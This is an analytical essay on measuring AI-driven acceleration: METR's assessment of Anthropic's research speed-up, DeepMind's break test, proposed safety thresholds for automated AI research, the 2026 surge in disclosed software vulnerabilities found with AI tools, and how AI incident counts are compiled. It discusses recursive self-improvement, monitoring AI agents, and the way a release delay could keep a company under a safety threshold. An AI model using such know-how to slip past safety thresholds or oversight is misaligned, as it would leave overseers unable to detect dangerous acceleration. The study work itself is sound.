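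The July policy compares current or expected progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

The benchmark data can't settle this, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains 2 and a slow baseline makes the ratio misleading. METR itself lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If Anthropic's fastest sustained past pace was 20 points a year, the same recent growth gives a ratio of 1.45. A company that wants to act before crossing the threshold would still have good reason to act on these numbers, because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects.

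### A steady line or a loop

AI that speeds up research could produce better AI, which would speed up research further, and this loop would make the slope keep rising. A new training method might raise the slope only once, and a larger model might add points without changing the slope.

In the sequence METR describes, other factors greatly increased the pace of progress in late 2025, then AI's share grew over the following year. METR's main fit nevertheless uses a constant slope since October 2025. If AI's contribution grew throughout that period, the other contributions must have shrunk by about the same amount to keep the slope constant. That is possible, for example if the gains from a breakthrough were running out, but it would be a coincidence. Similarly, the self-reported figures doubled within a few months, so if they tracked the pace of progress, the AECI should have curved sharply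 upward.

A milder curve would be very hard to detect. Suppose the annual pace rose smoothly from 20 points in October 2025 to 40 points a year later. The index would gain about 29 points, the same as on the straight line, and would stay within about 2.5 points of that line throughout. METR reports signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which would favour the curve, but the fitted slope can't show this.

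Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. On the second, he argues that doubling the pace through extra labour disproves the strongest claims that compute limits research, although compute could still become the bottleneck later. This inference assumes METR is right to attribute the speed-up to AI. If most of it came from reinforcement learning, the report provides much less evidence about whether labour can substitute for compute.

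Davidson anticipates part of this objection, arguing that if AI labour did not cause the speed-up, research effort must have become more productive, which strengthens the third stage instead. He concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderately changes his estimate of how likely progress is to keep accelerating after that. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on the loop, whereas METR's fitted line alone gives another 29 points.

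METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, and acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

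ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to its policy. If that analysis gave AECI scores with consistent dates and an index of reinforcement-learning compute, outsiders could test the delayed-breakthrough explanation without learning the methods involved.

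Results from new models will only slowly distinguish a steady trend from a feedback loop. Starting from 29 points a year in October 2026, a steady pace adds 7.3 points in three months, while a pace that doubles over the year adds 7.9. That 0.7-point gap is smaller than the difference between two versions of what appears to be the same model. The gap grows to 2.8 points after six months and 13 after a year, but by then the loop would have doubled the pace.

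## Google DeepMind's internal index and a non-significant change

Google DeepMind also tests whether its own progress has sped up, and its result looks quite different from Anthropic's. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October with the company's new flagship model, reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, an internal index built from 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The second slope is 1.3 times the first, but the difference was not statistically significant.

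"Significant" can mean either "large" or "unlikely to be due to noise". A 30% speed-up would be large enough to matter to most forecasters. The test shows only that noise could have produced it.

### The index and the date

Using 92 tests keeps any single test from moving the index much. But a model that is better than expected will usually do better on many tests at once, so the sample size for detecting a break in the trend is the number of models, not the number of test scores.

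The iXBT article doesn't explain why DeepMind chose 1 April. It is the start of a quarter, and DeepMind's figures on code written by AI also begin in April, so the date may just mark a reporting period. If DeepMind had instead searched the data for the date, the result would be further from significance. A badly placed date can also hide a break. If the pace really changed in July, for example, the period after 1 April would mix three slow months with the fast ones.

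Other things changed at Google that spring. Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader* reports that co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at an April meeting that the lab had to move faster. Even a clear break on 1 April could therefore have come from managers moving people and chips to Gemini.

### What six months of data could show

If an increase of 0.027 points a month is not significant at the usual 5% level, its 95% interval includes zero. The interval extends equally far above and below the estimate, so it also includes an increase of 0.054 points a month. DeepMind's data are therefore compatible both with no change and with a pace at least 1.6 times the old one.

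To go further, we have to assume something about the models. Suppose DeepMind scored one model every two months from April 2024 to October 2026, which gives 13 models up to the break date and three after it. Suppose also that their errors are independent. The table shows how often a test with a known break date would detect a change, depending on how far models typically fall from the trend:

| Typical error (points) | Chance of detecting a ratio of 1.3 | Chance of detecting a ratio of 2 | Ratio detected 80% of the time |
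|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 46% | over 99% | 1.4 |
| 0.10 | 26% | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 59% | 2.3 |

An error of 0.1 points is about one month of progress at the old pace. If the errors were much below 0.07, the observed difference would have been significant, so the top row is close to the best case for this set-up.

In the middle row, DeepMind would miss a real 30% speed-up about three times out of four, but would almost never miss a doubling. So the result is fair evidence against a change as large as the ratio of 1.9 that METR found at Anthropic, unless the errors are large or successive Gemini models share them. It is hardly any evidence against a 30% speed-up. If models keep arriving at the same rate, the chance of detecting a speed-up of that size rises from 26% to about 74% by April 2027.

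### Argon and the compute explanation

Argon lies above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up the research. If the fit includes Argon, that one model could account for most of the apparent speed-up. In the 16-model example, a final score 0.2 points above the trend would alone add 0.025 to the estimated change in slope, nearly all of the observed 0.027.

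The explanation is plausible, but testing it requires knowing the training compute of every model in the index and how much the index rises with compute. If ten times the compute adds 0.5 points, Argon would have needed about 2.5 times as much compute as the compute trend predicts to score 0.2 points higher than expected. One could estimate the effect of compute from the four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) if they share training methods and differ mainly in size. But if Google trained the smaller models on the output of the larger ones, the smaller models would score well for their compute, and the estimate would be too low.

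Investment pays for experiments and staff as well as training compute, so training compute alone would not be enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the evidence on AI-assisted research into inputs, the research process, and outputs. DeepMind's index measures an output, but DeepMind's explanation for Argon is about inputs. Monthly figures for experiment compute and headcount would show whether these grew faster in the months before Argon.

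Even then, subtracting the effect of investment could over-adjust, because early gains from AI-assisted research may have persuaded Google to buy more chips. The Next Web reported that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, described self-improving AI as an increasingly important part of the case for AI spending.

### Evidence from inside the lab

DeepMind also questioned 12 senior managers and specialists. They are well placed to notice a large change, but a 10% speed-up is hard to distinguish from a 30% one using a dozen people's impressions. People still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. Argon solves only about half the tasks in one of DeepMind's internal tests. Naam estimates that AI completes real work tasks at Google with 80% success when the tasks are about nine minutes long.

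AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still need human input. The share of changes that staff hand over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If delegated changes took no human effort and all others took equal effort, that rise would let the same staff make about 5% more changes. This is a rough lower estimate of the benefit, since AI also saves time on changes that people finish themselves. The estimate fits a modest speed-up better than a doubling, but code changes are only one part of research.

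These are judgments as well as measurements. thezvi says that AI companies increasingly run many tests and then judge the results as a whole, which works only if they take the spirit of their safety rules seriously. He also criticises the Argon report for changing which older Gemini model it compares Argon with, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, not the progress index, but an index of 92 tests also involves many choices.

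### Kavukcuoglu's account

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help build their successors. He said this self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

This can be true without contradicting the trend test. If AI assistance caused the entire increase of 0.027 points a month, it would account for 23% of the current pace, and the test would probably still have missed it. AI could contribute much more than that without steepening the trend, for instance if gains from other sources were getting harder to find. And Kavukcuoglu spoke several weeks after the report, when he could draw on newer models.

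The two accounts are harder to reconcile over Argon. The safety report attributes Argon's extra gains to investment and compute instead of AI assistance, while Kavukcuoglu credits self-improvement for the recent leap. Timing explains only part of the difference, because around Argon's public release Brin was already saying that Gemini models help to create the next Gemini, although he described Google as only beginning to do this.

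The safety report has the better evidence, because it includes a measured trend and the executives gave no figures. But its test is too weak to refute a moderate version of their claim. Rerunning the test with later and unreleased models would help. Brin said that Google would be a couple of models ahead of Argon by the time his remarks appeared, and at Anthropic the unreleased models made a lasting change of slope more convincing.

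### Defining a safety threshold by a break

DeepMind's safety framework has a threshold for AI that has accelerated AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gives no number, so it is unclear whether a ratio of 1.3 would count. OpenAI's threshold is a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the pace in the April 2026 version.

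Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a minimum threshold compatible with all three policies, which a model meets if it causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as trend for at least three months. They show that three months at this pace produces 12 extra months of progress, the same as a year at the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold. Reaching the higher speed takes more advanced AI, so a company that follows any of the three policies should already accept this threshold as a floor.

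The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a measure of progress. Anterola and colleagues prefer the ECI, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks as old ones fill up.
2. Fit a trend to a fixed baseline period and take its slope, $r_0$.
3. Compare the company's newest record-setting model with its most recent record-setting model from at least three months earlier.

If $C$ is a model's score and $t$ its release date, the company has crossed the threshold when

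$$\frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}} \ge 5\,r_0$$

They apply this to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. The index rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, which gives a ratio of 2.7. Measured from Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos, the ratio is 3.3. With Opus 4.5 as the starting point, Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

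### Fixed and moving baselines

The baseline has to stay fixed because a moving one absorbs gradual acceleration. Suppose the pace rises by 40% every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points a year | 10 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 38 | 54 |
| Ratio to year 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Ratio to the previous year | – | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Progress in year 5 is more than five times as fast as at the start, but a company that compares each year only with the one before would never report a speedup of more than 1.4 times.

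DeepMind's comparison could have this weakness because its baseline runs through the end of March 2026. If Gemini's progress had already sped up in 2024 or 2025, the baseline slope of 0.091 includes some of the faster pace, and the ratio of 1.3 understates the acceleration from "historical rates". Publishing the slope for 2024 alone would show whether the baseline has this problem.

A fixed baseline still requires choosing a period. Anterola and colleagues suggest either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and expect the second to give a somewhat higher trend if progress has accelerated. But with Epoch's ECI slopes from before and after April 2024, five times the baseline could mean 42 or 78 points a year, respectively. Regulators would need to choose the period before anyone knows which companies each option would favor.

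The measured rate also depends on the date attached to each model. A company could stay below the threshold by delaying a release, since the same gain spread over more months gives a lower rate. Delays also happen for ordinary reasons, and Reuters reports that Google had postponed its new flagship by two months because it lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding. Anterola and colleagues would ideally use the date a model became available inside the company, but this may require outside auditors.

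### Missed breaks and false alarms

If each score has a typical error of 2 points and progress continues at the baseline of 16.4 points a year, a three-month comparison will almost never cross a threshold of five times the baseline pace. It will reach at least double that pace about 7% of the time, so a company with a threshold of two would need a longer window or more models to reduce false alarms.

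The higher threshold misses a lot of real acceleration. Anthropic's pace since October 2025, which METR measured at 29 points a year, is only 1.8 times this baseline, yet Anthropic has said it may soon meet its own threshold. The measurement also lags, because researchers make the gains in a new model before that model can help them. By the time a company detects the faster pace, it already has a stronger assistant for the next round of development.

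A false alarm might lead a company to tighten security, monitor AI agents more closely and perhaps delay a release. These measures can be expensive, especially if competitors don't stop, and repeated false alarms would make people ignore the threshold. But the company can reverse most of them. If it misses a real break, progress continues at the faster pace without the extra protection. At five times the trend, three months spent waiting for confirmation would bring as much progress as 15 months at the earlier pace.

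If missing a break would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense once the probability of a break exceeds 10%. A conventional significance test does not calculate that probability or limit how often real breaks are missed. DeepMind's non-significant result is therefore a poor reason to postpone easy precautions, such as closer monitoring of its coding agents. Stronger measures, such as pausing a training run, could reasonably wait for better evidence.

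The cause of a break matters less for some of these decisions than for a forecast. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the trend in training or experiment compute changed at the same time, but also argue that faster progress can justify extra safety measures whatever its cause. Defenders have less time to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks whether the new capabilities came from more chips or from automated research. The cause matters more for deciding how long the measures should last, because acceleration from a temporary surge in compute should fade when the surge ends, while AI-driven research could keep getting faster.

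## The 2026 surge in disclosed software vulnerabilities

Many cyberattacks rely on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets an attacker break in, steal data or stop the software working. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), organisations published about 48,000 records of such flaws in 2025 and nearly 101,000 in 2026 by 21 November. AI tools are an obvious explanation for the increase, but the number of published records would also go up if people searched harder or changed how they keep records.

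### From flaw to record

Each record is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry, which gives a flaw a public identifier so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. Hundreds of authorised organisations issue CVEs, including software makers, open-source projects and security firms. A flaw typically goes through four steps:

1. A programmer introduces it, sometimes many years before anyone notices.
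2. Someone discovers it and privately tells the software's maker.
3. The maker releases a fix, and an issuing organisation publishes the record.
4. Attackers exploit the flaw on computers whose owners haven't installed the fix.

The order can vary because attackers sometimes find a flaw first. CVE statistics normally use the publication date, which can be long after discovery. In IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026), the co-founder of one issuing organisation says some flaws get a record almost immediately while others wait weeks or months, depending on the issuer.

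### METR's comparison

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* took January 2026 as a candidate break date and looked for changes of slope in many kinds of discovery. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. Its 2026 counts cover only part of the year, so the table converts them to annual rates:

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Counted up to | 2026 annual rate | Ratio to 2025 |
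|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 66 | 10.9 |
| curl (file transfer) | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 75 | 8.3 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 578 | 2.8 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 3,154 | 2.5 |

Without the conversion, Firefox's rise would look like 63% instead of 175%.

An annual rate assumes that the rest of the year will resemble the part already counted, and at Microsoft it did not. Monthly figures from IT之家's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026) show that Microsoft fixed 556 flaws from January to May, only 15% more than in the same months of 2025. From June to November it fixed 4,869, almost eight times as many as a year earlier. (Counts differ slightly between sources. For November, IT之家 gives 1,235 fixes, including 142 in the Edge browser, while Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026)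 gives 1,093, which is the same figure without Edge.)

Security fixes have also accelerated in other products. Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Firefox 160, released in November, fixed almost 100 CVEs, nearly half of Firefox's total for 2025.

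### When the rise began

Epoch's monthly totals for all software don't show a break in January:

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 |
| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | 2.6 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,924 | 3.5 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | 4.0 |

From April to October the monthly total grew by about 20% a month, doubling in just under four months. The rise began before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find vulnerabilities on its own, on 7 April. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) shows the counts for twenty large vendors already climbing in February. Epoch notes that people used Mythos Preview to find bugs before the announcement, which may have added to the March total.

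Publication lags discovery, so the search for flaws must have sped up before disclosures did. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL disclosed twelve flaws that the security firm AISLE had found with its AI system in the autumn and winter of 2025 (Schneier, 2026, *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*). Ten of them have 2025 identifiers, but METR's total of 6 for 2025 is too low to include them, so METR evidently counts by publication date. Moving all twelve to 2025 changes the counts from 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 to 18 and 27, and the ratio of annual rates falls from 10.9 to 2.5. This overcorrects somewhat, because some flaws found in the summer of 2026 were still unpublished in August.

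OpenSSL was one of many cases. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) reports more than 100 CVEs in over 30 projects, nearly all from the second half of 2025. The break in AI-assisted discovery therefore came before January 2026, while the break in the total number of records came slightly after it.

In July, Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* searched for the date when growth in monthly CVE counts sped up and found a very different one, October 2022. It fitted a segmented trend to counts since 2017 and chose the model by BIC, but the analysis came before the steepest months of 2026. It also used a Poisson model, which assumes that a month averaging 4,000 records will typically vary by only about 63. Real counts vary far more, from 3,009 in November 2025 to 5,432 the next month, so this model will tend to find breaks too easily. Empirical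 Security's breakdown by issuer is more useful. Only 24 of the 100 most prolific issuers had recently sped up, which suggests that METR's four examples were not typical at the time.

### New rules and minor flaws

Changes in record-keeping have caused jumps before. The Linux project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes it had carried over to older versions. The total number of CVEs rose sharply that spring, although Linux had not suddenly become less secure.

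Filling in old records contributed to the 2026 surge. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites figures from FIRST, an association of security teams, showing that GitHub's volume of security advisories had grown 449% in a year and that the number of CVE identifiers issued by the security firm VulnCheck had grown 3,119%. VulnCheck was working through a backlog of flaws that had no identifier. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that both organisations had been filling in old records. In November, issuers published more than 100 CVEs for one medical-records program, OpenEMR. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, explains that VulnCheck issued many of them in two batches.

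To reduce this effect, Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 notable organisations. The list excludes VulnCheck and includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products. The monthly count still reached about 2,500 in July, five times the record before Mythos Preview. Bulk cataloguing therefore can't explain most of the rise in serious flaws at large vendors.

Batching security fixes affects when vulnerabilities are recorded more than how many are recorded. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has started releasing security fixes more often instead of saving them up, which moves some records to an earlier month but adds none in the long run.

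Another possible explanation is that AI turns up mostly trivial bugs that people used to ignore. Epoch's figures for July to October point the other way:

| Severity | 2025 | 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1,327 | 6,294 | 4.7 |
| High | 5,127 | 22,413 | 4.4 |
| Medium | 7,793 | 19,893 | 2.6 |
| Low | 516 | 2,026 | 3.9 |
| Unrated | 1,007 | 3,311 | 3.3 |

High and critical flaws rose from 41% of records to 53%. Issuers usually rate their own flaws, so stricter scoring could explain part of this shift. METR, which used different sources and earlier data, found that counts of severe flaws had accelerated, but generally less than counts of minor ones. At curl, the share of low-severity flaws fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36. Of those 36, the AI-found flaws were rated low more often (12 of 15) than the others (10 of 21).

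### Better tools or more searching

The share of records that credit AI varies widely. METR found that AI was credited in 42% of curl's 2026 records, 11% of Firefox's and 1.3% of Microsoft's. At OpenSSL, it could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws, and another 9 came from finders with links to AI firms.

These shares are poor estimates of AI's contribution, because nobody has to say how they found a flaw. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in the Firefox 150 release alone, while METR counted only 37 AI-marked Firefox records up to August, though a single record can cover several bugs. Large vendors do much of their searching in-house. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google's own staff found 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July.

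Some of the AI marks may also be wrong. For 14 of the 15 AI-marked records at curl, the mark is based on the finder's job at an AI security company, not on a description of the method. Even without those 15, curl's annual rate would have been 44, almost five times its total for 2025. Either many finders used AI without saying so, or people were also searching more by other means.

The number of flaws found depends on how much effort goes into searching and how many flaws each unit of effort finds, and both have increased. Google's director of engineering for Chrome credits advances in AI models and "a corresponding investment". In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. METR adds that fear of attackers using AI may also have led companies to spend more on traditional searching.

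Companies don't publish how much time and money they spend looking for vulnerabilities, so nobody can say exactly how much of the surge came from better tools and how much from more effort. Firefox offers some of the best evidence that the tools improved. In early 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla spent two weeks searching the browser with Claude Opus 4.6 and found 22 vulnerabilities. Fourteen were high-severity, almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. At the 2025 pace, everyone searching Firefox would together have found about three high-severity flaws in two weeks. The comparison is rough because the cost of the search is unknown and a first search with a new tool picks up the easiest flaws.

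The quality of reports also changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a few months earlier, AI-generated bug reports were mostly known as "slop". More spending on the old tools would have produced more slop. Mozilla engineers, quoted by the Linux news site LWN (2026), wrote that computers until recently could not reason about code as human experts do, and now excelled at it.

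Bug bounties don't explain the rise in curl's CVE count. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026), curl stopped paying for bug reports in January because AI-generated ones were overwhelming its maintainers, yet the count kept rising. The project changed how it handles reports of low- and medium-severity flaws on 26 October, so analysts will need to treat that date as a possible break in curl's CVE series.

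Even with good data on effort, subtracting it would be an over-adjustment, since companies search more partly because the tools now work.

### Exploited flaws: low risk or delay?

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) tracked by VulnCheck grew 10% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of CVEs grew 45%. If AI were making attackers more dangerous as fast as it finds flaws, the two numbers should have grown at similar rates. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws.

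The extra flaws may add little risk. Defenders find and fix many of them before attackers know about them. Attackers also have limited time and need only a few good ways in, so a longer list of flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks.

It could also mean that exploitation had not yet caught up. For KEVs added in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication of the CVE and evidence of exploitation was 80 days. Many flaws published in May or June would therefore not have reached the list by the end of June, even if attackers eventually used them at the usual rate. (The median had been 120 days in 2025. Some of that drop may be mechanical, because a surge in new CVEs makes the average listed flaw younger.)

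Garrity partly dealt with the delay by counting only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Early exploitation had barely grown, which was good evidence that the added risk was low at that point.

The later figures look more like delay. According to Clubic, VulnCheck had added 1,363 KEVs in 2026 by mid-November. It added 495 in the first half of the year and 868 in the next four and a half months, an increase from 2.7 to 6.4 a day. CVE publication sped up about 2.5-fold between the same periods. KEVs have therefore nearly kept pace with CVEs since July, and the ratio of KEVs to CVEs for the year is still about 1.4%.

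The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a shorter list, which shows the same turn. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted these additions:

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 152 | 172 | 13% |
| August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | 111% |

Business Standard reported in July that CISA's list still showed no rise in exploited flaws. A doubling began in August, so an analysis that stopped in July would have missed it.

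Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found an increase in exploited flaws. The Record reports that Google counted 141 from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an annual rate 1.7 times as high. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI mainly to study published fixes and work out how to attack computers that lack them. If so, every published fix gives attackers more material, even when a defender found the flaw.

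KEV counts also have reporting problems. VulnCheck runs decoy computers that record attacks, and it now issues many of the CVEs too. After publishing the OpenEMR flaws, it put vulnerable copies of the program online, and the first attacks arrived within a day. It added eight OpenEMR flaws to its list, while CISA's list has none. More decoys would raise the count of exploited flaws even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. A change in CISA's criteria for listing a flaw could also affect its count.

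Neither list measures harm, since one exploited flaw may affect a single victim or thousands. CISA marks the flaws that ransomware gangs use, and 28 of its additions in 2026 have this mark, compared with 29 in the same period of 2025. So far, the evidence shows that attackers are using a wider range of flaws, but not that ransomware gangs are.

### Other kinds of discovery as controls

METR also examined series in which people try to improve algorithms. If AI had sped up every kind of technical discovery equally, these should have bent as well. It found no clear acceleration in three of them:

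- **Stockfish**, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013.
- **Gurobi**, which solves planning problems such as scheduling, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its annual releases from 2022 to 2025.
- **The matrix-multiplication exponent**, which describes how the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size, has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010.

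Only the Stockfish data test the candidate break date well. A third party plays each development version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent, so a change of pace in 2026 would soon show in the results. Gurobi's latest figure is from 2025, before the candidate break. Mathematicians have improved the exponent six times since 2010, or about once every two and a half years. Even if that rate had tripled in January, there would be almost an even chance of no improvement by August.

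They are also imperfect controls because the fields differ in investment and secrecy as well as in how well AI suits them. Companies have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, including $100 million of free AI use, and nobody has announced anything comparable for chess programs. Only one accepted change to Stockfish credits a language model, so its steady trend is weak evidence of what AI could do there if people tried. Software makers normally publish the flaws they fix so that customers install the updates, while AI companies have good reason to keep better algorithms secret.

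Every disclosed vulnerability, however minor, adds one to the CVE count, and decades of code contain many flaws that nobody has looked for. A series tracking the best algorithms changes only when someone beats the existing record. The same improvement in AI could therefore produce many more CVEs but hardly any new optimisation records.

The controls make it unlikely that a general speed-up in discovery caused the surge, but they can't separate the effect of better bug-finding tools from that of more spending on bug-finding, because both are specific to the same field.

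### How long the surge can last

Forecasters underestimated the surge even after it had started. In February, FIRST's central forecast for 2026 was 59,427 CVEs (Quinn, *CVE Count Could Hit 100,000 This Year, Warn Researchers*, 2026). In June, FIRST raised it to about 66,000, which Epoch's count passed in September. The February forecast's 90% interval did extend to about 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). If the October and November pace of about 550 a day continues, Epoch's count will pass that too, shortly before the end of December.

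Extrapolating growth of 20% a month much further would probably be a mistake. In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) endorses a comment suggesting that people now report bugs faster than programmers write them, and so are working through a long backlog. If so, the monthly count should eventually fall towards the rate at which new flaws appear. That rate may be rising, since AI now writes a lot of code.

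The published count could keep rising for a while after discovery slows. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, but VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVEs to the company by 9 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Some findings will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers still have to check and fix the rest.

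Two measurements would help show whether the backlog is running out. One is the age of the code containing newly found flaws, because as the backlog shrinks, a growing share of them should be in recent code. The other is how often separate searchers find the same flaw. The OpenSSH team has already seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a bug that AI had identified. If this became common across many projects, it would suggest that current tools have few flaws left to find. It would also mean that attackers with similar tools could find the unpatched ones.

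## Counts of AI incidents and AI-related abuse reports

An AI incident is an event where an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Most counts of these incidents depend on a journalist writing about the event and somebody adding the story to a database. Every published software vulnerability has an identifier and an organisation responsible for its record, but nothing similar exists for AI incidents. AI use is also growing, so the counts could rise even if the technology were getting safer.

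### What goes into a count

The number of recorded incidents is roughly a product:

$$N = U \times h \times p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{recorded}}$$

$U$ is the amount of AI use and $h$ is the harm per use. $p_{\text{noticed}}$ is the chance that someone notices a harm and connects it to AI, and $p_{\text{recorded}}$ is the chance that a noticed harm enters the database. These are two years from an imaginary database:

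| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 2.5 billion | 2.5 |
| Harms per million uses | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 10,000 | 12,500 | 1.25 |
| Chance of being noticed | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Chance of being recorded, if noticed | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Recorded incidents | 200 | 400 | 2 |

The count doubles even though harm per use halves and total harm rises by only a quarter. It would mislead a government that needs to know total harm to plan services for victims, and a company that needs to know harm per use to decide whether to use AI.

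On a logarithmic scale, the growth rates of the four factors add up, so a lasting speed-up of a given size bends the count's trend by the same amount whichever factor it occurs in. A break test may find the date of the bend, but it can't identify which factor caused the change. The factors also affect each other. After one shocking case, reporters look for similar ones, so a real rise in harm can also raise the chance that people notice it.

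The formula leaves out mistaken reports, which raise the count even though no harm occurred. In one set of abuse reports from 2025, mistaken reports outnumbered confirmed cases by 250 to 1.

### Two ways of gathering cases

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, uses two incident databases. One is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020 and accepts submissions from anyone. Human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for a case to qualify. Under the AIID's editing guide, a later story about the same event usually counts as another report, not a new incident. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable, but notes that editing by hand is slow and that coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile events.

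The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically picks out news stories about AI incidents and sorts them by country, industry and type of harm. At launch, it used 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, according to the OECD's announcement. In January 2026 the monitor's six-month average was 326 incidents a month, about eleven times the AIID's monthly average for 2025.

Both databases have changed how they work. The AI Incident Database project described its first thousand or so reports as "intentionally broad", and its editors have since developed more detailed rules. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and two schemes for classifying them. The project has also changed hosts since its founder began work on it in 2018.

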